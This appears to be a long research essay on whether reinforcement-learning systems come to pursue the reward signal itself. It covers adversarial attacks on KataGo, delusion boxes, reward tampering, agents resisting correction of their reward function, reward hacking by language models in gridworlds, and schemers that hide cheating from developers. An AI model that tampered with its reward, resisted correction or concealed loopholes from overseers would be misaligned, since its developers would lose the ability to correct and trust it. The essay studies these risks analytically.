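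*Scaling laws and Zipf's law in AlphaZero* (2024) may help explain where the errors occur. It reports that a few positions come up very often in AlphaZero's games while most are rare, and that training improves the network on the common ones first. Large rings are probably rare when two copies of KataGo play each other, so training would have done little to correct v there. Researchers had not declared the problem solved by December 2025, when *A Study of Solving Life-and-Death Problems in Go Using Relevance-Zone Based Solvers* (2025) listed these attacks among the known imperfections of programs trained in this way. It also listed the trouble ELF OpenGo, another strong program, had with ladders, a pattern beginners learn.

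The network's errors clearly can follow a pattern, and search does not always average them out. The results are strong evidence against the claim that search makes the leaf evaluator unimportant in practice, but they do not identify a goal other than winning that KataGo pursues. In these games the attacker steers KataGo into building a ring, and the experiments did not test whether KataGo would give up a sure win to build one. A person who was trying to win but had never learned that such rings can be captured would make the same mistake.

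### Games with known solutions

In chess and Go, nobody can check every move against perfect play. Kong, Ram and Yu (2026), in *AlphaZero in Sparsely Rewarded Games*, trained AlphaZero-type programs on two smaller games that a computer can solve exactly, Connect Four and Chomp. In Chomp, players take turns removing a square from a rectangular grid, together with everything below it and to its right. Whoever takes the top left square loses.

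The researchers also trained a second version with an extra term in the loss that pushed p towards the solver's moves. The search, its budget and the training of v stayed the same. Each version played 60 games against itself, spread over three training runs, and also chose moves in a few dozen positions that they had reached by random play.

| Game | Training | Moves that match the solver | Games without a mistake | Match in random positions |
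|---|---|---|---|---|
| Connect Four | Standard | 79% | 0 of 60 | 59% |
| Connect Four | With solver's moves | 85% | 0 of 60 | 77% |
| Chomp, 9 × 10 | Standard | 61% | 0 of 60 | 50% |
| Chomp, 9 × 10 | With solver's moves | 95% | 34 of 60 | 100% |
| Chomp, 10 × 11 | Standard | 47% | 0 of 60 | 40% |
| Chomp, 10 × 11 | With solver's moves | 100% | 60 of 60 | 83% |

The standard programs made their first mistake on the first move of every Chomp game on these rectangular boards, and on average within the first two moves in Connect Four. On square Chomp boards, the standard program found the winning move every time it had one in the games that Kong and colleagues printed. Square boards have a simple winning rule that rectangular boards lack: the first player takes the square diagonally next to the losing one, which leaves a row and a column of equal length, and then answers each move in one with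 the same move in the other.

Training p on the solver's moves was enough to produce perfect games on the 10 × 11 board, with no change to the search. The standard program's mistakes there came from what its network had learned, and the search didn't correct them. Even the improved program had mastered only the lines that follow from the usual starting position, as its 83 per cent in random positions shows. In their ICML abstract, Kong and colleagues describe the improved Connect Four program as near-perfect, which overstates how well it played, since it made a mistake in all 60 games.

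These results support Turner less than they first seem to, because perfect play is a stricter standard than the pursuit of reward. A program that searched successfully for the reward might be expected not to throw away a won game on its first move, but the reward in training depends on the result against an opponent that also makes mistakes. In 814 of the Connect Four positions, the player to move would have lost against a perfect opponent, yet in 14 per cent of them that player went on to win. A network that rates such positions above a sure loss is therefore right about the reward it can expect, even though a perfect opponent would win from them.

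The solver also ranks a quick win above a slow one, and a slow loss above a quick one, while AlphaZero's reward doesn't depend on how long the game takes. If this difference explains some of the mismatches in Connect Four, those mismatches don't reduce the program's reward.

Kong and colleagues kept the search budget fixed, so their experiment can't show how much more search the standard programs would have needed. They list varying the budget as future work and warn against extending their results to larger games.

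### Rewarding points instead of wins

If Go programs give up points in a won endgame because their reward counts only wins, a program that learns from points should play differently. Pasqualini, Morandin and colleagues (2022) tested this in *Leela Zero Score* with a version of Leela Zero for a small 9 × 9 board. Its network learned to predict the final difference in points instead of the winner, and its search compared moves by that prediction. The program trained on 1.4 million games against itself.

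One of the researchers, a strong amateur, then played 15 games against the program and won 14. In balanced positions, the program repeatedly played to extend its lead when it could have won narrowly, and lost as a result. It also seemed to avoid sacrificing a few stones for a better final result. It scored only 15.5 per cent in matches against a mid-strength version of SAI, a program for the same board that learned from wins and losses.

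Playing for more than a narrow win is what one would expect from a program that counts points, and it is the opposite of the cautious style that Branwen cites. During training, Pasqualini and colleagues replaced the old network with a new one only if the new one won at least 55 per cent of 400 games against it. The preference for a larger margin persisted even though this procedure selected for winning.

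This supports the view that such programs pursue what their designers reward, at least more than a fixed idea of good play. It doesn't settle whether the search or the network is responsible, because the researchers changed the reward in both. The program's gambles also failed so often that some were probably misjudgements, which would have lost points as well as games. The sample is also small, at 15 games against one person.

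According to Pasqualini and colleagues, KataGo already maximised a weighted sum of its chance of winning and a function of the expected margin. Both therefore affect its choice of move.

A more recent experiment added correlates of winning to the search itself. Boeckx and Neyt (2026), in *Integrating Potential-Based Reward Shaping into AlphaZero*, trained programs to play Othello, in which players try to finish with the most discs. They wrote a formula, Φ, that scores a position on seven features, including the number of discs, the number of available moves and the possession of corners. Whenever the search evaluated a new position, it used

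v′ = v + 0.15 (Φ(new position) − Φ(position before it))

The value output still learned from wins and losses alone. With this bonus, the program took slightly longer than an ordinary AlphaZero to reach the top level of a strong Othello engine. It learned faster than the ordinary program only when the network had an extra output trained to predict Φ, and this advantage shrank as the number of simulations rose. Boeckx and Neyt think that a program that searches more deeply finds good strategies without the hints.

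This slightly supports Branwen's view, since the influence of the correlates faded as the search grew. But the researchers measured how fast the programs learned, and they switched the bonus off for the test games. They did not test whether a program with the bonus would take a corner even if doing so lost the game, which would show whether it was pursuing corners or winning.

### What the loss optimises

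Martin and Sandholm trained a version of AlphaZero to maximise its score directly, and it did better than a version with the same network and search trained on the usual loss. In one task, described in the longer account of the experiment, the program had 50 steps to visit as many of 20 targets as it could on a 10 × 10 grid, with a reward of 1 for each. As this version's score rose during training, the errors in its value and policy predictions hardly fell.

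In this program, v remained a poor forecast of future rewards, but the search still used it to collect more of them. A leaf evaluator can be useful even when its numbers are wrong, if it ranks positions in a way that leads a short search to good moves. The usual loss instead trains v to forecast the result accurately and p to agree with the search.

This complicates Branwen's claim that the training method makes no difference to what the program optimises. His convergence argument still holds, because a search that always reaches the end of the game does not need v. But the two versions differ when the search is short. AlphaZero's v is on the same scale as the score of a finished game, so the search can sensibly average the two. Training on the score alone gives v no particular scale. The program that earned more reward was therefore comparing moves using worse estimates of reward.

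Extending this to chess would be risky. The searches were short, and the program played alone, whereas AlphaZero plays against an opponent. Rewards also arrived throughout the task, so even a short search could find some of them without relying on v. A search of 800 simulations that mixes hundreds of estimates with the results of finished games might depend much more on the accuracy of those estimates.

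## Wanting the reward signal and wanting what it measures

A Go program that secures a narrow win may be pursuing victory or the number that its training process records for victory. In an ordinary game the two always occur together, so we can't tell from its moves which one it is pursuing. Theorists have studied the difference in planners that can affect the number directly and so could get it without doing the task.

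### AIXI and the delusion box

Turner accepts that AIXI optimises reward, which it does by definition. Martin, Everitt and Hutter (2016) describe it as a universal solution to the reinforcement learning problem. AIXI starts with every computer program that might be generating its observations. Each extra bit of length halves a program's weight, so a program 10 bits shorter than another counts about 1,000 times as much. AIXI drops the programs that conflict with what it has observed and uses the rest to predict.

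Given its history h, it then picks the action a with the highest value:

V(ha) = Σ ρ(o|ha) · [r + V(hao)]

Here o is a possible next observation, ρ(o|ha) is its probability, r is the reward it contains, and V(hao) is the value of acting as well as possible from then on. The sum runs over all possible observations, and the agent looks a fixed number of steps ahead. The formula has no term for the task. Reward is part of what the agent observes, so any way of changing the observation is also a way of changing the reward.

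In *Delusion, Survival, and Intelligent Agents*, Ring and Orseau (2011) imagine giving agents of this kind a "delusion box", a device between the world and the agent's senses that the agent can program. They argue that the reward-maximising agent will program the box to show it the highest possible reward at every step.

They also work out how sure the agent must be that the box exists. Let P be the probability it assigns to the box existing, and let r̄ be the reward per step, on a scale from 0 to 1, that it expects if it leaves the box alone. Using the box is worth at least P. Leaving it alone is worth at most P × r̄ + (1 − P), which assumes full reward in every world without a box. Using the box is therefore better once P exceeds 1 / (2 − r̄). An agent that expects 0.5 per step will use the box by the time it is 67 per cent sure, and one that expects 0.9 will use it by the time it is 91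 per cent sure.

Two of the other agents that Ring and Orseau considered also use the box. One seeks a goal defined by its observations, so it programs the box to display the goal. Another tries to predict its observations, so it programs the box to display something easy to predict. Only an agent that seeks knowledge of its environment avoids using the box constantly, because the box would hide what it could still learn about. The weakness therefore comes from measuring success by what reaches the agent's senses, and reward is one case of this.

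Ring and Orseau argue that an agent that has given itself full reward is not harmless if the world can overwrite its code. In their simplified case, the only possible replacement is a program that sets the box to 0. The reward agent's best policy is then the same as that of an agent whose only aim is to survive. *Asymptotically Unambitious Artificial General Intelligence* cites their work as a reason why nobody can make AIXI solve arbitrary tasks, given its "eventual degeneration into reward hijacking".

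Ring and Orseau describe their results as statements and arguments rather than theorems. They also build the pursuit of reward into the agent, so their results show what follows from that aim but not whether training would produce it.

### Judging the future by today's reward function

An agent could also rewrite the function that computes its reward. Everitt, Hutter and colleagues (2019) show in *Reward Tampering Problems and Solutions in Reinforcement Learning* that a planner's incentive to do so depends on which version of the function it uses to evaluate future states. A standard reward maximiser adds up the rewards it expects to receive, each computed by the function it will have at that time. A planner can instead use its current function to evaluate every future state.

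Suppose the rubbish robot has ten steps left and can bin one can per step, for a reward of 1 each. It compares this with two other plans:

- It spends four steps reaching the computer and changing the scoring program to return 1,000 at every step, then stands idle for six steps.
- It spends two steps propping a phone in front of the bin's camera. The phone then plays a video in which five cans fall per step, for eight steps.

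| Plan | Scored by the function in force at the time | Scored by the present function, from predicted camera images | Scored by the present function, from predicted cans in the bin |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bin ten cans | 10 | 10 | 10 |
| Rewrite the scoring program | 6,000 | 0 | 0 |
| Play the video | 40 | 40 | 0 |

A robot that uses the first scoring method will rewrite the program. A robot that uses the second can also predict the high reward that would follow, but it judges the plan by its present reward function, which gives an idle robot nothing. Everitt and colleagues trace this design to Schmidhuber's work on programs that can change any part of their own code. This design doesn't protect the camera, though, so the robot will play the video. Only the third method makes binning cans the robot's best plan.

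That third method resembles Hibbard's 2012 proposal to compute reward from the agent's beliefs about the world rather than from its raw observations. It works only if the reward function can read those beliefs correctly and the agent's observations sometimes reveal how the task is going. The agent also needs an accurate model. *Wireheading, the Delusion Box and Model-Based Utility Functions* accepts this requirement but points out that a bad model causes simpler disasters anyway, as when a person mistakes a pistol for a hair dryer.

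Using the current reward function causes its own problem when that function is wrong and people want to correct it. In Everitt and colleagues' running example, an agent pushes rocks and diamonds into a goal area. Its designers want diamonds, but its first reward function mistakenly gives +1 for a rock and −1 for a diamond. Passing a tile that represents the user corrects the function. Two other tiles let the agent flip either reward itself.

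| How the planner judges the future | What it does |
|---|---|
| By the function in force at the time | Sets both rewards to +1 and collects rocks and diamonds |
| By the present function, taking into account that a new function would change its later actions | Avoids the user and collects rocks |
| By the present function, ignoring that effect | Lets the user correct it and then collects diamonds |

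The second planner doesn't try to increase its reward signal and never tampers with its reward function, yet it resists correction because a later version of itself that collected diamonds would score badly under its current reward function. A planner that is indifferent to the reward signal can therefore still be hard to correct. The third planner accepts correction because it chooses each action as if it would keep following its current reward function, even though it won't.

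These results depend on assumptions that may fail outside a model. One is that the reward function affects the world only through the agent's actions. If others can inspect the reward function, an agent might edit it to convince them that it will cooperate. Everitt and colleagues also study only incentives. They say that an agent has an incentive to tamper if it can and if tampering would raise the reward it observes. This doesn't show that a particular trained system will notice the opportunity or respond to it.

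### An agent that must work out what its reward is for

The robot in these examples already knows how its reward works. In *Advanced Artificial Agents Intervene in the Provision of Reward*, Cohen, Hutter and Osborne (2022) consider an advanced agent that has to learn its goal from its rewards. They argue that the data will always be ambiguous. When people send a large reward because they like some state of the world, the agent may conclude that they liked the sending of the reward instead, and no observation can refute this.

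The robot, for instance, might consider two hypotheses, that reward depends on cans landing in the bin and that it depends on the log file recording a 1. Every can so far has been followed by a 1 in the log, so the robot's experience fits both. It could use the phone to tell them apart. If the video adds a 1 to the log and the robot gets reward, the robot has refuted the first hypothesis. No such test can count against the second, because the training process takes the reward from the log.

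A failed experiment would also take only three steps, two on the phone and one to see that no reward comes, and the robot could still bin seven cans. If the experiment works, the robot gets 40. It is therefore worth trying whenever 40p + 7(1 − p) exceeds 10, where p is the probability that the video will work. This is true when p is above about 9 per cent.

An agent that learned in this way to control its own reward would have a reason to stop people from taking that control back. In an article for The Decoder, Cohen and Hutter concluded that humanity would probably not survive the deployment of a sufficiently advanced reinforcement learning agent.

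The conclusion depends on every assumption in the table below. Towards AI's *Can Reinforcement Learning Agents Learn to Game The System?*, a summary of the paper, covers the last two and acknowledges that the assumption about the range of actions fails for simple systems with restricted actions.

| Assumption | Objection |
|---|---|
| The agent tries to get reward, whatever reward turns out to depend on | Training may have given it some other goal, such as a full bin, so that it never treats reward as evidence about what to pursue |
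| It thinks of the hypothesis that reward depends on the record | A narrow program may have no way to represent the record |
| It doesn't start with a strong preference for the hypothesis that reward depends on the task | Designers might be able to build in such a preference |
| It sees the value of an experiment, and the experiment costs little | A system that wants to keep its present goal may avoid the experiment, as in Turner's argument about the button |
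| Its range of actions is wide enough to include some way of controlling the record | Designers can restrict its actions |
| It can defeat people who try to stop it | People may notice early attempts, while the system is still weak enough to shut down |

The first assumption is the one on which Cohen and colleagues disagree with Turner. It holds by definition for AIXI, and the second and third are then easy to accept, because AIXI considers every computable hypothesis and gives more weight to simpler ones. For a network trained by policy gradients, the first assumption is what is in dispute, so the argument can't establish it. The last two depend on how capable the agent is and become more plausible as systems gain access to computers and networks.

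Cohen and colleagues discuss five remedies and have concerns about all of them:

- myopia, in which the agent plans only a short way ahead
- imitation of people
- quantilization, in which the agent picks at random from a set of fairly good actions instead of taking the best one
- risk aversion
- inverse reinforcement learning, in which the agent infers what people want from how they behave

### Why chess cannot separate winning from reward

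Everitt and colleagues note that tampering can arise when an agent acts in the same environment that computes its reward. AlphaZero's moves change only the position on the board and can't affect the code that records the result, which runs outside the game. Its search looks ahead only through board positions, so it can't represent a plan to change the record.

Winning and reward coincide exactly, so a program that aimed at checkmate and one that aimed at having a reward of 1 recorded would play the same moves if they used the same search. Reversing the scores inside the search doesn't separate the two aims either, because those scores represent the result of a game, and no part of the program treats them as predictions of what reward will be recorded.

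In one respect AlphaZero resembles the planner that uses its present reward function, since it scores every finished game in its search by the current rules. It does this because it has no model of how the scoring could change, not because its designers wanted to prevent tampering.

A fault in the training code could make winning and reward diverge without giving the program any information about how reward is recorded. Suppose the code recorded a win for White whenever a white rook reached the far right corner, whatever happened afterwards. Training would push the value output, v, close to 1 for such positions, and the search would steer towards them. White would collect more reward than by playing good chess. If an engineer then repaired the fault, the frozen program would still head for the corner in its next match. A program that pursued the recorded number and had information about the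 repair would go back to playing for checkmate.

MuZero is somewhat closer to a planner that pursues the signal, because its search adds up predicted rewards. Everitt and colleagues mention a bug in some versions of a Super Mario game that lets a player run arbitrary code by making a particular sequence of moves. If MuZero made such a sequence in training and it raised the score, the model would learn to predict the extra points and the search would plan for them. But the model would represent the effect only as points that follow certain moves, which would give the search no basis for looking for other ways to exploit the machine.

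### What AlphaZero would need

Before a planner can deliberately pursue its reward signal at the expense of the task, it needs four things:

1. **A model that includes the reward mechanism.** It must be able to predict that some action will change the camera image, the scoring program or the log.
2. **Plans scored by the predicted signal.** It must prefer the future in which the number is higher, even if the task goes undone.
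3. **Experience or knowledge that separates the signal from the task.** It must have seen one without the other, or have learned in some other way that this can happen.
4. **The means to act.** Some sequence of its actions must actually reach the mechanism.

| | AlphaZero | MuZero in a video game | Ring and Orseau's reward agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Models the mechanism | No | Only as points that follow moves | Yes, after exploring |
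| Scores plans by predicted signal | By the rules and by estimates of the result | Yes | Yes |
| Can tell signal from task | No | Only if it finds a fault in the game | Yes |
| Can reach the mechanism | No | Only through a bug | Yes |

Engineers could connect AlphaZero to the computer that stores its results and add typed commands to its list of moves. The search would then have to predict what each command does. Whether the program tampered with the record would depend on how it scored the outcome. If it still counted only checkmates on the board, a command that edits the record would be a wasted turn. But if it counted the number that the record would show, it would edit the record as soon as the search found the right command.

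A system can have the aim but lack the means, and may then do its task well for years without showing the aim. The third condition doesn't require experience, since a system that can read might learn from a manual how its grader works. A simple policy can habitually press a reward button without meeting the first three conditions, but only a system that meets them will look for a button it has never pressed.

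### What reward means once training is over

To say that a system still pursues reward when it no longer receives any, one has to specify what the word now refers to. It could be:

- the score that a search such as AlphaZero's computes for its own use
- the number that the training process would have computed for the same behaviour
- an actual entry in a log, if anyone is still keeping one

The second and third lead to different behaviour. A robot that pursues the number training would have given has no reason to care whether the scoring program is running. It keeps doing what used to score well, including playing videos to an unconnected camera.

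A robot that wants a real entry in the log has to consider whether anyone is grading it. Suppose it thinks there is a 1 in 20 chance that someone is, whatever it does. Its expected reward is then 0.5 for binning ten cans and 2 for playing the video. Both are a twentieth of what they were, so their order is the same and the robot acts as it did in training. If it is certain that nobody is grading and that it can't change this, every plan has an expected reward of 0, so its aim no longer favours one action over another. If it can switch the grading back on, that becomes its best action.

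Everitt and colleagues model agents that keep receiving reward while in use. They expect many of their results to carry over in some form to systems that gather data and learn in separate phases, but they leave the details to later work.

### Gridworld tests

*AI Safety Gridworlds* (Leike, Martic and colleagues, 2017) presents some of these problems as games in which an agent moves around a grid of at most 10 by 10 cells. Each game has a reward function for training the agent and a performance function, hidden from the agent, that measures how well it does what the designers want.

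In the boat race, the agent is supposed to sail clockwise around a track, and it gets 3 points for each arrow tile it enters in the right direction. It can earn just as much by stepping back and forth over one arrow. In the tomato garden, the agent gets reward for each tomato that looks watered, and putting a bucket over its head, which acts as a simple delusion box, makes them all look watered.

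A third game shows what happens when an agent ignores changes to itself. A flask of whisky is worth 5 points and a gold coin 50, but after drinking the whisky the agent moves at random 90 per cent of the time. The Q-learning algorithm values each action as though the agent will behave perfectly afterwards, so it counts the 5 points but underestimates how hard the coin will be to reach. Sarsa learns from what the agent actually does next, so it learns to avoid the whisky. Everitt and colleagues suggest that the same difference may make Q-learning indifferent to changes in its reward function, while some versions of Sarsa take them into account.

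Leike and colleagues trained two kinds of agent for a million steps per game. Both learned to collect the visible reward quite well but did poorly on the hidden measure wherever the two differed. The researchers said this was to be expected, since the agents had no way of knowing what the designers wanted. The result is also weak evidence that the agents cared about the signal, because an agent that learned during training to stand at the bucket may have acquired only that habit.

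Researchers have since adapted these games for language models. *Discovering Agentic Safety Specifications from 1-Bit Danger Signals* (2026) recasts five of them as office work. The boat race, for example, becomes a support desk where the agent can game the figures for resolved tickets. Çağatan and Zhao (2026), in *Reward Hacking in Language Model Agents*, kept the grids and presented them as text. They first tested four models that had not been trained on the games. The prompts showed the grid, the model's own symbol and the four possible moves, but did not mention a goal or a reward.

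| Model | Absent supervisor (visible / hidden) | Boat race (visible / hidden) | Tomato garden (visible / hidden) |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1-mini | 14.8 / 0.4 | −19.0 / −14.0 | 10.7 / 3.6 |
| GPT-5-mini | 28.1 / 13.4 | 9.4 / 12.7 | 13.3 / 3.4 |
| Qwen3-235B-Instruct | 22.5 / 5.4 | −19.9 / −9.1 | 5.0 / 5.0 |
| Qwen3-235B-Thinking | 25.8 / 12.3 | 24.1 / 48.4 | 7.8 / 3.8 |

Çağatan and Zhao interpret the gaps between visible and hidden scores as specification gaming. But the models hadn't received a reward or been told that one existed, so the gaps can't show that they were pursuing it. In the boat race, GPT-5-mini appeared to exploit the visible reward by stepping back and forth over one arrow, but Qwen3-235B-Thinking earned more than twice as much of that reward by sailing full laps.

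The absent supervisor game is more informative. A short route to the goal crosses a tile that deducts 30 points if a supervisor is present, which happens in half the games. The hidden measure deducts the 30 points whether or not the supervisor is there. Suppose the goal is worth 50 points, each step loses 1 point, and the short route takes 7 steps and the safe one 11. An agent that always takes the short route averages 28 visible points and 13 hidden ones, almost exactly GPT-5-mini's result. An agent that maximised visible reward would take the safe route whenever the supervisor was there, and would average 41 visible points and 26 hidden ones. Çağatan and Zhao confirm that all four models preferred the short route whether or not the supervisor was present, so none of them behaved like a reward maximiser.

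A good hidden score can also be misleading. In a game that tests whether an agent tries to avoid being shut down, Qwen3-235B-Thinking scored very well because it mistook the shutdown tile for an object to pick up.

Çağatan and Zhao then trained smaller Qwen2.5 models, with 1.5 to 14 billion parameters, on four of the games. They used GRPO, a policy-gradient method that compares several attempts at the same task and strengthens the better ones. Before training, the models scored near the bottom on both measures. In the boat race, the models with 7 and 14 billion parameters learned to step back and forth, which earned about 22 visible points and almost no hidden ones. The researchers also tried changing the prompt, giving the models a longer record of past moves, assigning credit more precisely to single steps and adding a bonus for varied output, but these changes did not lead the models to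 safer strategies.

The researchers blame a failure of exploration. The models found a behaviour that earned reward, and training strengthened it before they had tried anything else. This explanation fits Turner's account of reinforcement well, but it fits less well with the paper's remark that the models have a strong prior toward maximising reward, since a full lap would have earned at least as much reward as the loop.

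In the supervisor game, the effect of training varied with model size. Two of the three runs with 7 billion parameters ended near 25 visible points and 10 hidden ones, close to what an agent gets by always taking the short route. The model with 14 billion parameters reached about 40 visible points and 25 hidden ones, as expected if it had learned to take the safe route only under supervision. A reward maximiser would score this way, but so would an agent with a habit of avoiding the tile when the supervisor's symbol is on the screen. Çağatan and Zhao also had to stop this run before it had fully converged.

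The tomato garden comes closest of these games to tampering with the signal, but the researchers did not train any model on it. Training alone wouldn't show whether a model wanted the reward signal. Researchers would have to train a model until it used the bucket, tell it that the bucket no longer affected its score, and see whether it went back to watering tomatoes.

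## When training produces a system that pursues reward

Telling a trained model that the bucket no longer works is a useful test only if some trained systems would change their behaviour in response. Branwen argues that even policy-gradient training can produce such systems, because a network may learn a method very different from the one used to train it. A model-free algorithm such as REINFORCE might produce a network that tracks its rewards and changes its behaviour when they change. If so, Turner's claim could be false even for model-free methods, the only ones he applied it to.

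### Two arms that swap

Branwen's example is a two-armed bandit, a standard test problem modelled on slot machines. Suppose the left arm pays 1 on 80 per cent of pulls and the right arm on 20 per cent. The first network has no memory and no input, so it can learn only a probability for each arm. REINFORCE trains it until it picks left 99 per cent of the time, which earns about 0.79 per pull.

Training then stops and the payoffs swap. The network keeps picking left and now earns about 0.21. If training resumes with a step size of 0.1, it takes about 900 pulls under the average update to bring the two arms back to equal probability, because the network so rarely tries the right arm.

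The second network is recurrent, meaning it carries some of its internal activity from one step to the next and so has a memory. At each step, it receives its last action and the reward that followed. The same algorithm trains it, but on episodes in which the arms swap at random, on average once every 100 pulls.

The best way to use this input is to keep estimating the chance that the arms have swapped. The worse arm fails four times as often as the better one, so each failure multiplies the odds of a swap by four. After a long unbroken run of successes on the left, the estimate develops like this:

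| Failures in a row on the left | Chance that left is now the worse arm | Best next pull |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1% | Left |
| 1 | 6% | Left |
| 2 | 21% | Left |
| 3 | 51% | Right |

A recurrent network that has learned to approximate this policy will switch after about three failures even with its parameters frozen, because its internal activity still changes. Branwen concludes that REINFORCE has in this case produced an algorithm that optimises reward, much as AlphaZero's tree search does.

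The switch doesn't prove that the network plans, though. Branwen himself points out that a programmer could replace such a network with a one-line rule, such as "after three failures in a row, change arms". The rule responds to reward just as quickly without predicting anything.

Memory alone isn't enough either. If the left arm had been better throughout training, reading its rewards would not have helped a recurrent network, which would probably stay with the left arm too. Training has to include tasks in which the rewarded action varies, and the network needs some way to identify it.

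### Learning with frozen parameters

Wang, Kurth-Nelson and colleagues (2016), in *Learning to reinforcement learn*, trained recurrent networks on problems of this kind. Their first network played 20,000 episodes of 100 pulls, each with a new pair of arms whose chances of giving a reward were set at random. The researchers then froze its parameters and tested it on 300 new pairs. It beat two standard bandit algorithms, UCB and Thompson sampling, and only Gittins indices, a method close to ideal play, did better. Without the reward among its inputs, the network did no better than chance. The published curves average the best five of 100 training settings, so they show what this training can achieve more than what it usually does.

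Another task had eleven arms and five pulls per episode. Nine arms gave 1 point, a target arm gave 5, and the eleventh gave between 0.1 and 1, an amount that identified the target. A player who ignores the eleventh arm and tries the others until they find the target averages 11 points per episode, while one who starts with the eleventh arm averages 20.55. The network learned to start with the eleventh arm, giving up reward on the first pull to get more later.

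The task most relevant to the dispute over planning resembles the rat's maze. In a simplified version, action A usually leads to room X and action B to room Y, but each leads to the other room one time in four. Suppose the player chooses A, ends up in Y and finds a reward there. A habit learner repeats A because it came before the reward, while a planner switches to B because it is more likely to lead back to Y. The network's choices followed the planner's pattern, though a model-free algorithm had trained it. Wang and colleagues caution that other explanations can account for this pattern.

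In *RL²* (2016), Duan, Schulman and colleagues independently obtained similar results. The networks received past rewards as inputs and kept their memory across several episodes of the same problem. The table gives total reward, averaged over 1,000 new bandit problems.

| Problem | Random choice | Trained network | UCB | Gittins indices |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 arms, 10 pulls | 5.0 | 6.7 | 6.7 | 6.6 |
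| 10 arms, 100 pulls | 49.9 | 83.5 | 82.4 | 82.8 |
| 50 arms, 500 pulls | 249.6 | 438.9 | 457.6 | 463.7 |

The network scored lower than the Gittins method on the largest problem. To find out why, Duan and colleagues trained the same kind of network to imitate the Gittins method, and it matched that method's score. The network could therefore represent a better policy than the one reinforcement learning had found. Training had produced a system that adapts to reward but does not maximise it.

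DeepMind's Adaptive Agent extended the approach to a large range of simulated tasks. *Human-Timescale Adaptation in an Open-Ended Task Space* (2023) reports that the agent adapts to new tasks within a few interactions, about as fast as human players. It did better with more parameters, a longer memory and a richer range of training tasks. According to a review, *Meta-Learning and Meta-Reinforcement Learning* (2026), the agent had one to six attempts at each task during training and used a Transformer as its memory.

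Language models are also Transformers, and their prompts can include scores for earlier attempts. Reinforcement learning on tasks that show such scores could therefore teach a language model to adapt to them in the same way, though the bandit results can't show how readily this would happen.

### The reward on display

In these experiments, the network received the reward as an input, and the training process used the same number to change the network's parameters. The two copies always matched during training, so good performance can't show whether the network pursues the number used for training or only the one it receives as input.

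Once the parameters are frozen, reward no longer changes the network, which can respond only to the display. If an experimenter reversed the display, showing 0 for a success and 1 for a failure, a network that had learned to follow the display would settle on the arm that succeeds less often.

A bandit has no task apart from the payoff, so it can't separate reward from what the reward measures. Duan and colleagues also trained agents in a maze that would allow a better test. Reaching a target earned 1 point, and each agent visited the same maze more than once. In the test, the reward display would stay at 0 when the agent found the target on its first visit, then show 1 when it crossed an empty square. If the agent headed for the empty square on its second visit, it would be pursuing the display, whereas if it returned to the target, it would be pursuing the task.

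Suppose the agent chose the empty square and training then resumed, still giving real reward only for the target. The agent would learn to ignore the display. The displayed number is therefore a correlate of reward, and Turner could say that the network has learned to pursue it as another network learned to pursue the corner of a maze. But this correlate is an exact copy of the reward, and it leads the network to whatever earns reward in new tasks. A system that follows such a copy has many of the properties that worry people about reward-seekers.

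To pursue the training number itself, a system would have to know something about the training process that the display doesn't show. Language models can have such knowledge, so researchers can try changing it. *Measuring Reward-Seeking by Instilling Contrastive Beliefs* (Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues, 2026) describes a test from Apollo Research and OpenAI that gives models opposite beliefs about which features of an answer earn reward, then compares what they write.

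The accompanying paper, *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (2026), uses features of programming style that don't affect code quality, such as whether a program builds a list with an explicit loop or with Python's shorter notation. A change in a model's belief about the grader gives it a reason to change style if it pursues reward, but not if it pursues only good code. The paper limits its claims to the coding tasks it tested, because a model may attend to reward in one setting and not in another. A change of style also wouldn't show whether the model values reward for its own sake or as a means to something else.

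### What the selection of behaviour can explain

Training can evidently produce systems that pursue something very close to reward. The behavioural selection model, published in December 2025, is a framework for thinking about when this happens. It defines a motivation as any pattern in a network that makes some actions more likely, and it is used to consider how much influence each motivation will have once the system is in use. A motivation gains influence if the actions it makes more likely lead training to strengthen it.

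Redwood Research's *Fitness-Seekers*, an essay of January 2026 by Alex Mallen of that AI safety organisation, summarises the model and builds on it. The model arranges the possible targets of a motivation on a causal graph. In simplified form, the graph is a chain:

action → result of the task → reward → return → influence on behaviour in deployment → consequences of that influence

Deployment here means the period in which people use the trained system. The model picks out three families of motivation that can all score about as well as possible in training:

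| Family | What it aims at | Example in the rubbish robot |
|---|---|---|
| Kludge | A mixture of things early in the chain | Puts cans in the bin, avoids its shaded edge and keeps the gripper clean |
| Fitness-seeker | Influence in deployment, or something just before it, such as reward | Wants the log to record a 1 |
| Schemer | A consequence of having influence | Wants to cover the city in green bins, and earns reward so that people will keep using it |

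Selection for reward can't favour one motivation over another when both score equally well, as in Turner's example of the red object. Which motivation training produces then depends on what Redwood Research calls implicit priors, meaning everything other than reward that makes one motivation easier for training to find or keep than another. The graph is therefore more useful for listing possible motivations than for predicting which one will occur.

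### Why reward has close rivals

Redwood Research considers reward-seeking plausible for two reasons. First, it is a single goal that applies to every task, so every task can strengthen it. Second, it requires no reasoning about a distant plan. A schemer has to remember that it is earning reward for the sake of something later, and that reasoning may fade during training if it never changes the schemer's behaviour there.

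Both reasons apply equally to other goals near reward in the chain, so anyone who finds reward-seekers plausible on these grounds should find the other fitness-seekers plausible too. For example, a system might want the highest return for each separate action, or it might want developers to select and deploy it, whatever its score.

Systems that pursue reward can behave differently depending on whether they pursue it over the whole episode or only for the current action. Suppose the training process scores two actions in an episode separately, so that each action's return counts only its own score. The first action can earn 3 points and leave the second with 0, or earn 1 point and leave the second with 5. A system that pursues reward over the whole episode takes the 1 point first, for a total of 6, while a system that pursues the most reward for its current action takes the 3. If the only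 reward comes at the end of the episode, as is standard for language models, the two systems behave identically.

The details of an algorithm can also prevent a higher return from reinforcing an action more. PPO, for example, limits how much one update can change the probability of an action. Suppose returns above 4 have no more effect than a return of 4, and a system must choose between a certain return of 4 and an even chance of 10 or 0. A system that maximises return would gamble, because the gamble returns 5 on average. But on average the gamble is reinforced only as much as a return of 2, so training would favour a system that takes the certain 4.

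A model that pursues reward may want it only for its current episode or for all its copies. Redwood Research defines an episode as the set of actions that share a reward, so if a model cheats on a task and a separate exercise then rewards it for admitting this, the exercise is a new episode. A model that wants reward only on its current episode will admit to the cheating, while one that wants reward for all its copies may hide it so that developers don't fix the loophole.

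Redwood Research suggests detecting reward-seekers with honest tests, in which developers put a model in an isolated system, give it full control of its parameters and training, and tell it truthfully what they have done. A model that seeks reward on the current episode should set its reward to the maximum, even if this means it will never be deployed, whereas one that seeks deployment should leave the controls alone.

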